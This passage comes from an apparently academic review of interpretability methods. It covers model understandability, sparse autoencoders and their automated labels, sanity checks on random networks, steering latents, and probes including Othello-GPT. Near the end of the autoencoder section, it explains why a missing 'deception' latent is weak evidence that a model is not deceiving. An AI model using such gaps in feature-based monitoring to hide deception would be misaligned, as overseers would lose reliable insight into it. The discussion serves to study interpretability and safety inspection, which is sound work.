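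In Chirimuuta's view, the older models were intelligible because they suggested a wiring diagram, included an explicit assumption about how neurons encode information, were roughly linear, and had an input-output function that researchers could inspect. In a trained network that function is hidden, and until it is recovered, researchers cannot use the network to explain why neurons compute this function rather than another. Better interpretability tools might one day recover it, but Chirimuuta argues that the trade-off would remain, because nobody could look at an equation with so many nonlinear terms and sense what a change would do. Since the false models provide more understanding than the accurate ones, she concludes that understanding does not require truth.

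Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that she confuses how easy a model is to understand with how much it helps people understand the brain. In their example, a system's behaviour depends on five factors. Bob's model adds up two predictors, and he understands it perfectly. Alice's model has a predictor for each of the five factors, but she forgets one and sometimes mixes up the weights. Suppose the true weights are 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and every factor has the value 10. The right answer is 27, Bob gets 20, and Alice gets 26 if she forgets the fifth factor. Crook and Kästner conclude that Alice understands the system better than Bob does, although he understands his model better than she understands hers.

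This is a good reply to the claim that the trade-off is unavoidable. It gives less support to the view that prediction alone is enough, because Alice's predictors approximate real factors in the system. If she had five unnamed numbers that happened to give 26, she would be in the same position as someone consulting the oracle. Crook and Kästner expect understanding to come from combining many models and other sources, and say that whether complex models deepen it is an empirical question.

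Chirimuuta expects the trade-off wherever a system has complex nonlinear dependencies and researchers want to predict its behavior outside controlled conditions. A large language model in public use is such a case. The two-node induction circuit is easy to keep in mind but covers little of the model's behavior, and a graph that covers more may be too large for anyone to reason with.

### Opacity or missing evidence?

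In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that the main obstacle to understanding is *link uncertainty*, her term for a lack of evidence connecting a model with the thing it is about. She denies that the main obstacle is the model's complexity or opacity.

She starts with the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 checkerboard model of segregation. Each coin on the board stands for a household that moves if more than 70% of its neighbours belong to the other group. With eight neighbours, a household stays if three are like itself and leaves if only two are. The board ends up segregated even though no household demands a majority of its own kind. It does not matter whether a person moves the coins by hand or a computer moves them with hidden code. The model showed how segregation could arise from individual preferences. To explain why real cities are segregated, researchers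 also needed evidence that people move for such reasons, and they found limited evidence of this only in the early 1990s.

Sullivan applies this to Deep Patient, a network trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people. It beat competing models in a test on 76,214 patients and 78 diseases. One of its makers said that they could build such models but did not know how they worked. According to Sullivan, the network can already show that schizophrenia is predictable from past records. To explain why a particular patient develops it, doctors would need evidence that the network responds to factors that make a difference to the disease and not to proxies for them. She grants that a complete black box would prevent understanding, but thinks such networks are not complete black boxes because researchers know enough about how engineers design, train and check them.

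To find evidence for a link between a model and a phenomenon, researchers need to know what in the model to compare with the phenomenon. They could test Schelling's explanation because they knew the cause it proposed, a preference for similar neighbours. Deep Patient provides no such cause. Before doctors can ask whether the patterns behind its predictions also matter to the disease, someone has to find out what the patterns are, which means making the network less opaque. So if understanding means knowing a correct explanation, opacity does limit it, by making the link harder to test. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan also argues that researchers need both stronger outside validation and greater transparency where a wrong conclusion could do more harm.

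A linear probe supports Sullivan's view when the network itself is the target. The probe is fully open to inspection, yet in the toy layer its direction has no effect on the next unit. The researcher lacks evidence that the network uses the direction, and examining the probe's weights more closely would not provide it.

### The case of Feynman diagrams

Physicists have long worked with pictures whose meaning they dispute. In 1948 Richard Feynman introduced a way of drawing the interactions of electrons and light. In the simplest diagram of two electrons repelling each other, a wavy line joins two solid ones. It appears to show one electron emitting a photon, a particle of light, and the other absorbing it. Feynman thought in terms of particles moving through space and time, but Freeman Dyson, who derived the diagrams from quantum field theory in 1949, treated them as shorthand for the terms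 of a long sum.

There are good reasons not to read a Feynman diagram as a literal account of a particle interaction. To get a probability, physicists have to add up the contributions of all the diagrams with the same incoming and outgoing particles and then square the total, so no single diagram records what happened. The inner lines also have combinations of energy and momentum that no particle reaching a detector could have. Yet the philosopher Letitia Meynell has argued that the diagrams represent something and are more than calculating devices.

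Physicists could use Feynman diagrams without first settling this question. Each point where a wavy line meets a solid one contributes a factor proportional to the electron's charge, and two such points together contribute a factor of about α, or 1/137. Adding one more internal photon adds two points, so the new diagram usually contributes roughly a hundred times less. Physicists can therefore tell which diagrams to calculate first before working out any integrals. For the electron's magnetism, the diagram with one extra photon gives a correction of α/2π, or about 0.00116, and experiments also give about 0.00116.

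The use of Feynman diagrams satisfies de Regt and Dieks's criterion well. They count visualisation among the tools for understanding, and a diagram can be such a tool without resembling what it represents. Stuart's account fits too, since the historian David Kaiser showed in *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005) that young physicists learned the diagrams largely by working with people who already used them. Elgin could call the story of the exchanged photon a felicitous falsehood. Khalifa would look for the explanation in the theory behind the diagrams, and could credit physicists with knowing that explanation regardless of what the lines depict.

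In electrodynamics, Dyson derived the rules for using the diagrams from that background theory. Physicists therefore knew which diagrams to draw, what mathematical expression belonged to each line, and roughly how much accuracy they lost by leaving out the more complicated diagrams. The dispute was only about what the lines depict.

Physicists also used the diagrams without such support. Feynman was using his rules before Dyson derived them, and trusted them partly because they reproduced known results. In the 1950s, physicists drew similar diagrams for the forces inside the atomic nucleus, where the number corresponding to 1/137 was about 15. More complicated diagrams could then matter more than simple ones, so physicists could not safely stop after the first few, and the diagrams no longer gave the precise predictions that had made them famous. Kaiser describes how Geoffrey Chew and others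 still found the diagrams useful as guides to reasoning, even though they rejected the field theory from which Dyson had derived them.

Like Feynman diagrams, circuit diagrams have clear rules for reading their nodes and arrows, but people disagree about what the parts mean. Interpretability, however, has no counterpart to Dyson's derivation. Researchers have no general rule for working out how much the parts omitted from a circuit contribute to the output, so they have to measure it in each case. The physicists' success therefore suggests that people can understand a system without agreeing on what every line in a diagram depicts, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so without any theory connecting the diagram to the system.

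### Four tests

Crook and Kästner list three signs that someone grasps a phenomenon: she can make rough predictions without exact calculation, answer a wide range of questions about it, and intervene on it or at least describe how to. These signs and Khalifa's comparison of rival explanations give four tests for any interpretability representation.

*Does it predict new cases?* Even Hempel would require this. The cases should differ in kind from those researchers used to build the representation, as sarcastic reviews differ from plain ones. A representation can pass this test and still miss what matters. The Transmitter describes a transformer that was trained on simulated orbits and learned to predict how planets move, but did not recover the laws that govern them.

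*Does it predict the results of interventions?* A researcher should be able to say beforehand how deleting or strengthening a direction will affect the output. She would fail this test if she relied on the film-review probe to identify what the toy network uses, or if she expected every head in the parentheses experiment to support the nesting rule. The test matters most for Stuart's practical skill and for any explanation that claims to identify causes.

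*Does the representation let a person foresee behaviour without running the network?* This test applies de Regt and Dieks's criterion to interpretability. A second deep network might predict a language model's mistakes very well on new cases, but its user has to run it each time and learns nothing she could apply in her head. The induction head circuit passes this test for repeated names. If Chirimuuta is right, representations that pass this test will often do worse on the first one as networks become more complex.

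How far a researcher has to rule out rival readings of her evidence depends on what she claims. The direction *u* might track praise or cheerful adjectives. "I was promised a wonderful, moving film" contains two such adjectives and no praise, so a high score for that sentence would favour the second reading. A researcher who says that the network represents praise has to rule out that reading. If she says only that her probe agrees with reviewers' ratings, she can leave the question open for as long as the agreement holds, just as physicists could leave the meaning of their wavy lines open because their predictions did not depend on it.

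## What can be predicted from a feature map and its label?

A label on a feature map is a prediction about new inputs. Someone who labels a unit "dog snout" expects new photographs of snouts to activate it. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed ways to visualize what the filters of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, respond to. According to Barez and colleagues, Zeiler and Fergus found that early layers detected edges while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Other researchers examined individual units in language networks and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

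From 2017, Chris Olah and others published studies in the online journal *Distill* that used *feature visualization*. In its best-known form, a computer starts from random pixels and adjusts them step by step until a chosen unit is as active as possible. The resulting picture shows what activates the unit most, but other things may activate it too. A unit that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars may yield a picture of a cat, and a label based on that picture would not predict the unit's response to cars. This kind of response to unrelated things is called polysemanticity, and it led researchers to study directions instead of single units.

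### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that researchers train to copy the activations of a larger one by way of a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Let *h* be the activations at one point in a language model, a vector of *n* numbers. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns *h* into a longer vector *z*:

*z* = max(0, *Eh* + *b*)

Each row of the matrix *E* holds the weights for one entry of *z*, which researchers call a *latent*. The numbers in *b* raise or lower each latent's threshold, and the maximum replaces negative results with zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild *h*:

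*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ + *c*

Here *d*₁ to *d*ₘ, the columns of *D*, are directions in the model's activation space, and *c* is a fixed offset. The decoder multiplies each direction by the activation of its latent and adds up the results. Training adjusts *E*, *b*, *D* and *c* to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over a great deal of text:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

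The first term is the squared distance between the original activations and the copy. The second adds up the activations of all the latents, which penalizes using them, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Designers usually fix the length of the direction vectors, since otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by pairing tiny activations with very long vectors. A design called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only a set number of the largest activations. Researchers train a related device, the transcoder, to imitate a step of the model's computation, and use it to draw circuit diagrams.

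The list is usually 16 to 64 times as long as *h*. For example, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model with 2,304 activations at each such point. Between 80 and 320 latents were active at a time.

The loss doesn't refer to dogs, coffee or any other concept. The reason to expect the latents to match concepts comes from the two encoding hypotheses introduced earlier. The linear representation hypothesis is that the activations are a weighted sum of feature directions, *h* = *a*₁*f*₁ + … + *a*ₘ*f*ₘ. The superposition hypothesis is that there are more of these directions than dimensions, and that only a few of the weights are nonzero at any moment. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O’Neill et al., 2025) cites recent evidence that networks encode features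 this way. If they do, the decoder's directions *d* might line up with the network's own directions *f*.

### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest useful example has a layer with two units and three features. The features' directions are arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart: *f*₁ = (1, 0), *f*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and *f*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The projection of any one onto another is the cosine of 120 degrees, or −0.5, and this overlap is called *interference*.

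When only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the activations are (1, 0). Projecting them onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing negative numbers with zero gives 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. When the first two features are present together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come out at half strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel out and the activations are (0, 0), the same as when no feature is present. Superposition therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2022 that small networks trained on such sparse artificial features store more of them than they have dimensions.

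An autoencoder has to infer the features from the activations, and more than one answer can fit. The point (1, 0) is *f*₁ alone, but it is also 1.5*f*₁ + 0.5*f*₂ + 0.5*f*₃, because equal amounts of *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ cancel. The loss penalises total activation, which is 1 for the first description and 2.5 for the second, so training favours the first. This is the right choice if the features are in fact sparse.

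The same penalty on total activation can also lead to a wrong answer. Suppose the first two features often occur together and the autoencoder has a spare latent with the direction (0.5, 0.87). That latent can represent the pair with an activation of 1, whereas the two separate latents would need a total of 2. The autoencoder can therefore lower its loss by adding a fourth feature, although the network has only three.

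Korznikov and colleagues tested recovery on a larger scale. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents. When every feature was equally common, three of the four designs captured about 67% of the variation in the activations, but one of these three came close to only 3 of the 3,200 true directions. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Both encoding hypotheses were true of these data by construction, so knowing how a network stores its features doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found them.

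### Labels written by a language model

There are too many latents, 73,728, to label by hand. OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* described a way to label neurons with GPT-4, and researchers later applied the method to latents. A language model reads passages that activate a neuron or latent and writes a label. Using only the label, a model then predicts its activation on each word of other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. In fuzzing, a test that takes less compute, the model is given several passages with highlighted words and uses the label to identify the passages where the highlighted words are the ones that activate the latent.

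Such a score depends on the passages in the test. Suppose a latent responds to the letters "coff", and a language model has labelled it "coffee". The activations in this table are invented:

| Passage | Actual activation | Predicted from "coffee" | Predicted from "the letters coff" |
|---|---|---|---|
| black coffee | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| coffee shop | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| cold coffee | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| green tea | 0 | 0 | 0 |
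| late train | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| blue door | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *oak coffin* | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| *double espresso* | 0 | 8 | 0 |

On the first six passages, predictions from both labels have a correlation of 0.99 with the actual activations. With the last two included, the correlation falls to 0.50 for "coffee" and stays at 0.99 for "the letters coff". Ordinary text mentions coffee far more often than coffins, so a random sample may never reveal that the "coffee" label is wrong.

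A label can also be too vague to be proven wrong. Leo Gao, who worked on *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, noticed that its labels were too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) therefore proposed two stricter tests. The first checks whether the unit is active on all the texts that fit the label and on no others. The second checks whether changing the unit changes how the network handles the concept. Even the labels to which GPT-4 assigned the highest confidence had high error rates on the first test, and the second test found little causal effect.

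### Good labels for networks that have learned nothing

If a high score showed that training had put a concept into the network, a network with random weights should score low. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using open language models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

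They trained autoencoders on the activations of each trained model and of three random versions of it. The first version had the weights from before training. For the second, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The third was the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words or parts of words. As a control, they also ran the trained model with a fresh random vector for each occurrence of a word, so it received no consistent information about the text. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote labels for 100 latents from each autoencoder and then took the fuzzing test.

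For the largest model tested, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The random versions did relatively badly in the smallest models, so the score can sometimes separate them from trained ones. An earlier study of single-layer transformers also found a clear difference between trained and random versions.

One of the random networks had a latent labelled as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. The passages that activated it most included "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", so it evidently responds to the letters "Stark". A random network would preserve these letters because random multiplication keeps a sparse sum sparse. If the activations are a sparse sum *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + …, multiplying them by a random matrix *W* gives *a*₁*Wf*₁ + *a*₂*Wf*₂ + …, which has the same coefficients but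 new directions. Words that were distinct at the start remain distinct, and an autoencoder can find them. Heap and colleagues also consider that a random network may make its activations sparser than its inputs, and leave open which effect matters more.

They also measured how widely each latent's activation spread over different words. In random networks, latents tended to respond to one or a few words. In the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, and some latents responded to many different words and still fitted their labels. So they do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks. They add that an autoencoder might describe a random network faithfully, since passing words along is a simple kind of computation. That seems a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't make the label score evidence of learning.

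Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In some runs they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, in others they did the same to the encoder's weights, and in others they let the directions move only a little from a random start. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on labels, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69, compared with 0.72, on detecting a known concept with a few latents, and 0.73, compared with 0.72, on changing one fact in the model's output without disturbing others. Successful editing therefore does not show that the autoencoder has learned the right directions either.

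One can object that "a little" meant up to 37 degrees, which gives a direction considerable room to adapt to the data. Even when the directions are fixed at random values, the encoder can still learn when each latent should be active, which is what the label describes. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against treating the directions as a list of the network's parts than against using the labels to make predictions.

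There is also a simpler reason to doubt that list. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds learn different features. The seed is the setting that determines the random numbers from which training starts. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that the loss levels off while the directions are still close to their starting points, which would help to explain the instability. Two autoencoders may each have found a different part of a much larger set of real features, but then neither dictionary is complete. The labels for each dictionary could still predict its own latents well.

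### Coffee and coffins

Labels matter most to someone who wants to control a model. Anthropic's researchers extracted up to 34 million latents from Claude 3 Sonnet and showed that strengthening one could change what the model wrote. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce such results on Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used published autoencoders for all 32 layers, about a million latents in total, with labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini.

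The basic results held up. A latent in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and its response was stronger the closer a sentence was to the subject. The unaltered model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. Strengthening the latent by a coefficient of 2 made the model write about coffee instead.

Another latent, in layer 29, had the label "references to coffee" but also responded to "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and asked the model to continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket". The latent behaved consistently, and a better label, "coff", would have been enough to predict both its activations and the effect of suppressing it. A latent for a string of letters may also be less surprising in layer 29 than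 in a middle layer, because layer 29 is close to the output, where the model selects its next token.

Other failures are harder to fix. A latent labelled as referring to drinks, particularly wine and coffee, responded to "cup of poison" but not to "coffee" alone. Another, labelled as being about climate change, was active on nearly 97% of all words and word parts. Ronge and colleagues also compared five coffee latents in layer 18 by choosing ten terms to fit each label. The latent with the matching label was the most active on only two of the five lists.

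Even when a label described a latent's activations well, it sometimes gave only the general subject of the change that steering produced, not the specific result. Steering with a tennis latent at a coefficient of 1 changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a coefficient of 2 produced tennis. Steering with a latent that responded to racing pigeons made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird.

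Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that these examples are selected, so we cannot use them to estimate what share of a million labels is wrong. Still, the examples show that a reader cannot tell whether a label is good just by reading it, and Anthropic's researchers have described automatic labels as hypotheses. Ronge and colleagues recommend asking less about what a feature represents and more about what happens when someone manipulates it. They compare this with medicine, where regulators approve drugs on evidence of their effects without knowing every molecular pathway. This predictive reading would require far more testing than most labels have received.

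### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, who works on autoencoders at Google DeepMind, wrote the essay on the strong feature hypothesis mentioned earlier. The hypothesis is that a network represents everything it computes with as linear directions, and that each direction has a single meaning which people can understand in isolation. If both were true, a long enough list of labelled directions would describe the whole computation. Smith thinks some researchers' plans presuppose the hypothesis, such as the plan to make a network safe by checking every one of its features, though he does not say that many researchers would defend it openly.

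He doubts that the world divides into simple concepts for the catalogue to list. "Dog" may be one concept or a combination of breeds, and it is unclear whether "greyhound" should have its own entry. A catalogue can also grow without improving. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes. An autoencoder with enough latents may learn nine directions, one for each combination, just as adding a fourth direction lowered the loss in the two-dimensional example. In the extreme case, it could use one latent for every passage in its data, which would reproduce the data without explaining it.

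Some directions might have a clear function but no meaning outside the program. For example, programmers often use a counter to track how many times a step has run. If a network had such a counter, researchers couldn't learn its purpose from any collection of text passages, because it would correspond to nothing in the text. They could understand it only by working out the procedure that uses it.

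Smith's most far-reaching objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without storing it in any particular place. AlphaZero, a chess program, combines a network with a search through possible moves. If it prefers one move to another because a long search gave better results, there may be no place in the system that holds the reason. A safety inspector who looked through the network's activations for a feature corresponding to that reason would not find one. Smith grants that language models have no explicit search of this kind, so the example shows that such tacit knowledge is possible, not that language models have it.

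Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions, and considers autoencoders useful for exploring a model and finding examples of worrying behaviour. But he rejects the inference from these successes to the claim that everything works this way. Joshua Engels and colleagues found direct evidence against that claim in 2024, when they showed that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Defenders can widen the definition of a feature, as Barez and colleagues do when they count any suitable geometric structure. But this makes the hypothesis harder to refute, and a list of labelled directions no longer follows from it. Smith later thought he should have been more confident in his essay's criticism.

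### From a prediction to a claim about the network

Labelled latents have mixed results on the four tests proposed in the previous section. They often predict new cases if those cases resemble the passages used for labelling. They predict the effects of interventions less reliably, because researchers choose labels by looking at what activates a latent. Ronge and colleagues point out that, in Anthropic's measurements, activation was a poor guide to a latent's influence on the output.

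A label helps people roughly predict behaviour without running the model. Anyone can guess what strengthening a coffee latent will do. Predicting the joint effect of the 80 or more latents active at once is much harder, and a reader has to run the model to learn which ones are active. Researchers can also rule out some rival readings more easily than others. A few sentences about coffins are enough to decide whether a latent represents "coffee" or "coff", but sentences like these can't decide between two dictionaries trained from different seeds, because each may describe its own latents correctly.

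The easiest way to find where a theory becomes necessary is to follow one latent, such as the reliable one for coffee in layer 18. To predict that it will be active when the next text mentions espresso, a user needs only the encoder's formula, the label and a record of past successes. She does not have to believe the two encoding hypotheses, although the engineers who designed the loss had them in mind. She can even predict that strengthening the latent will make the model write about coffee, and check this by trying it.

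When she says that the network *has* a coffee feature, she is claiming that *d*, a direction that suited the autoencoder's loss, is also one of the directions *f* that make up the network's activations. This claim requires the linear representation hypothesis, and the superposition hypothesis too if there are more such directions than dimensions. It also requires a reason to think that this autoencoder found the right directions. Sparsity alone doesn't provide one, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that single units in a transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each position in a text separately, give as sparse a description as autoencoders do.

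Inferring something from the absence of an active feature depends even more on theory. An inspector who finds no active latent labelled "deception" can conclude that the model is not deceiving anyone only if deception always involves its own direction, the autoencoder has found that direction, and its label is correct. In the experiment with artificial activations, where every feature did have its own direction, the autoencoders mostly missed the rare features. If a model rarely deceives people, the lack of a deception latent is therefore weak evidence that it never does.

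## What does a successful probe show?

Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder find directions first and label them afterwards, whereas those who train a probe first choose a property, such as whether a review is favourable, and then look for a pattern in the activations that predicts it. The meaning of the probe's output is therefore clear from the start, but its relation to the network's own processing is less clear. Between 2016 and 2019, as Barez and colleagues recount, researchers catalogued many properties that probes could read from language networks, including syntactic categories and sentence length. It was often unclear what they could conclude from a probe's success in reading one of these properties.

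### How researchers train and test a probe

A linear probe for two classes computes a probability:

*ŷ* = σ(*w* · *h*)

Here *h* is the vector of activations, *w* holds the probe's weights, and σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ) turns any number into a probability. With more than two classes, the formula becomes softmax(*Wh*), where *W* has a row of weights for each class and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. In the two-class case, each example changes the weights by a small step:

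*w* ← *w* − α(*ŷ* − *y*)*h*

The correct label *y* is 1 for a favourable review and 0 for a hostile one, and α sets the size of the step.

In the three-unit layer used earlier, "What a lovely film" gave the activations (2, 1, 0) and "What a dreary film" gave (0, 0, 3). If the probe's weights all start at zero, it gives both sentences a probability of 0.5. With α = 0.2, training on the first sentence changes the weights to (0.2, 0.1, 0), and training on the second then changes them to (0.2, 0.1, −0.3). After these two steps, the probe gives the first sentence a probability of 0.62 and the second 0.29. Researchers repeat such steps over many examples while keeping the network's own weights fixed. This direction differs from the earlier *u* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), though both separate the two sentences.

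Researchers then test the probe on examples they kept out of training. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, calls a probe successful if its average loss on these examples is below a chosen threshold. The loss also has an exact meaning in information theory. The entropy *H*(*Z*) is the average uncertainty about a property *Z*, and the mutual information

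*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

is the amount by which knowing the activations reduces it. A probe's expected loss is never lower than the remaining uncertainty *H*(*Z* | *h*). If half the reviews are favourable, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit, so an average loss of 0.2 bits means that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the verdict. A probe that fails sets no upper limit, because a better one might succeed.

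### When the probe does the work

A network computes its activations from its input, so they cannot contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does. A powerful enough probe might work out the grammar from whatever traces of the words remain, which is one reason researchers prefer simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that anyone who wants to measure information should not always choose the simpler probe. In one of their tasks, the language model BERT held at most 12% more information than a control that gave each word the same vector in every sentence, so most of what a probe could read from BERT was available from the words alone.

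In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to detect probes that merely memorise. In a *control task*, every word gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs, so "dog" might always count as a verb. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can do well only by memorising each word's label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a linear probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 65% on the random labels, while a deeper probe scores 96% and 91%. The linear probe's selectivity is 30 points and the deeper probe's is only 5, so memorisation could account for much of the deeper probe's accuracy on parts of speech.

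A selective probe is better evidence that the activations hold the property in an accessible form. But it might still read a direction that the rest of the network doesn't use, as the film-review probe did in the toy layer. Researchers have to intervene to find out whether the network uses the property.

### A network that plays Othello

The best-known case in which researchers did both involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so whether a move is legal can depend on discs that have changed colour many times.

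Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. It had eight layers and 512 activations at each position in the list. It received only the names of tiles, not the rules or a picture of the board. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the preferred move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games and 5.17% for the one trained on championship games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check that the network had not just memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that began with it. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

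They then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The table gives the error rate at the layer that worked best.

| Kind of probe | Random network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random legal games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Non-linear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

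The non-linear probe has an extra layer and computes softmax(*W*₁ max(0, *W*₂*h*)). An error rate of 1.7% is roughly one wrong tile per board. The non-linear probe did far worse on the random network, even though that network's activations also preserve some information about the moves. If the probe had been working out the whole board from such traces, it should have done nearly as well there, so training must have made the board easier to read.

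To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues ran the training procedure in reverse, so to speak. They kept the probe's weights fixed and changed the activations:

*h* ← *h* − α ∂*L*/∂*h*

The loss *L* now measured how far the probe's answer was from a board with one chosen tile flipped to the other colour. Li and colleagues repeated the step until the probe gave the altered board. Because later layers could recover the original board from earlier activations, they made the change again at each layer up to the last. If the network's choice of move depended on the board information, it should now prefer moves legal on the altered board. They found that they could use the representation to control the network's output in this way.

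### Black and white, or mine and yours

The high error of the linear probes suggested that the network had no simple linear code for the board. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda et al., 2023) showed that a linear probe could read the board once each tile was relabelled as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move.

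Arithmetic explains why the labels make such a difference. For an occupied tile, let *m* be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when *m* × *t* = 1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe can only form a weighted sum such as *am* + *bt*. For a black disc, *m* and *t* are either both 1, which gives *a* + *b*, or both −1, which gives −(*a* + *b*). These two sums cannot both be positive, so no choice of weights identifies every black disc. A non-linear probe can compute *m* × *t* and recover the colour, so it does part of the calculation itself.

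We can check this explanation against the first study's figures. A linear probe that identified every empty tile but guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong on about 23.5% of all tiles, which is half of the 47% that are occupied. For the network trained on random games, the linear probes' errors ranged from 20.4% to 23.1%, depending on the layer. These errors are roughly what we would expect if the network stored whose disc was on each tile rather than its colour.

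Linear codes also allow a simpler intervention. Yetman (2025) reports in *Representation in large language models* that Nanda and colleagues added a vector to the activations at each layer to flip one tile from "yours" to "mine" or the reverse. The network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Late in a game, however, the network often computed its next move before it computed the board, probably because almost every empty tile is then a legal move. A probe can therefore read the board accurately when the network hardly needs the board to choose a move.

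One could argue that the new labels were only a better fit. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" into a colour, and a computer could have tried both sets of labels and kept the one with the lower error. Someone who only wants to read the board could use either study's probe without having a view on how the network stores it.

But the linear representation hypothesis gave researchers a reason to keep looking after the first linear probes failed. The game also gives a reason to expect relative labels. The rule about trapping discs is the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours", so a network that uses these categories needs to learn it only once. The choice of labels therefore belongs to a theory of encoding, the middle of the three levels described at the beginning. This choice implied that adding a vector would change the network's moves in a particular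 way, which Nanda and colleagues could test. It matters that these labels are short and already have a role in the game, because a researcher who could invent any label after seeing the activations could make almost any code look linear.

### The vehicle and its content

Under the earlier distinction between vehicle and content, which of Othello-GPT's states carry the information about the board is a question about vehicle, and what those states represent is a question about content. The online essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* illustrates the question about content with a vision network that may represent dogs or merely fluffy-looking things.

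Harding argues that one vector of activations is not a vehicle by itself, because a message is informative only relative to a way of decoding it. An observer cannot interpret a single flag on a ship without the code it belongs to. In Othello-GPT, the vehicle is the whole pattern of activations that a layer produces across many positions in many games. The same pattern can carry several contents, such as the owner of one disc and the number of moves played. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, adds that a network may contain several kinds of vehicle, so a code that works for one content may not work for all.

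### Harding's three conditions

Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three conditions drawn from the philosophy of cognitive science. She offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation, so philosophers can still disagree about the details.

The pattern must carry *information* about the property, and a successful probe is enough to establish this. Othello-GPT clearly meets the condition.

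The network must also *use* the information to perform its task. To test this, a researcher makes the activations less informative about the property and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a language model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If the model uses information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two figures closer to 50% each. A change from "is" to "was" would not be evidence of this use, because "was" is singular too.

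The intervention must leave other information intact, which is difficult. A popular method is to train a linear probe, delete the direction it finds, and repeat on what remains until no linear probe succeeds. Harding points out that a non-linear probe may still detect the property afterwards. The deletions may also damage information about a second property if its direction overlaps with the deleted ones. She therefore recommends training probes for other properties too, and checking that their outputs hardly change.

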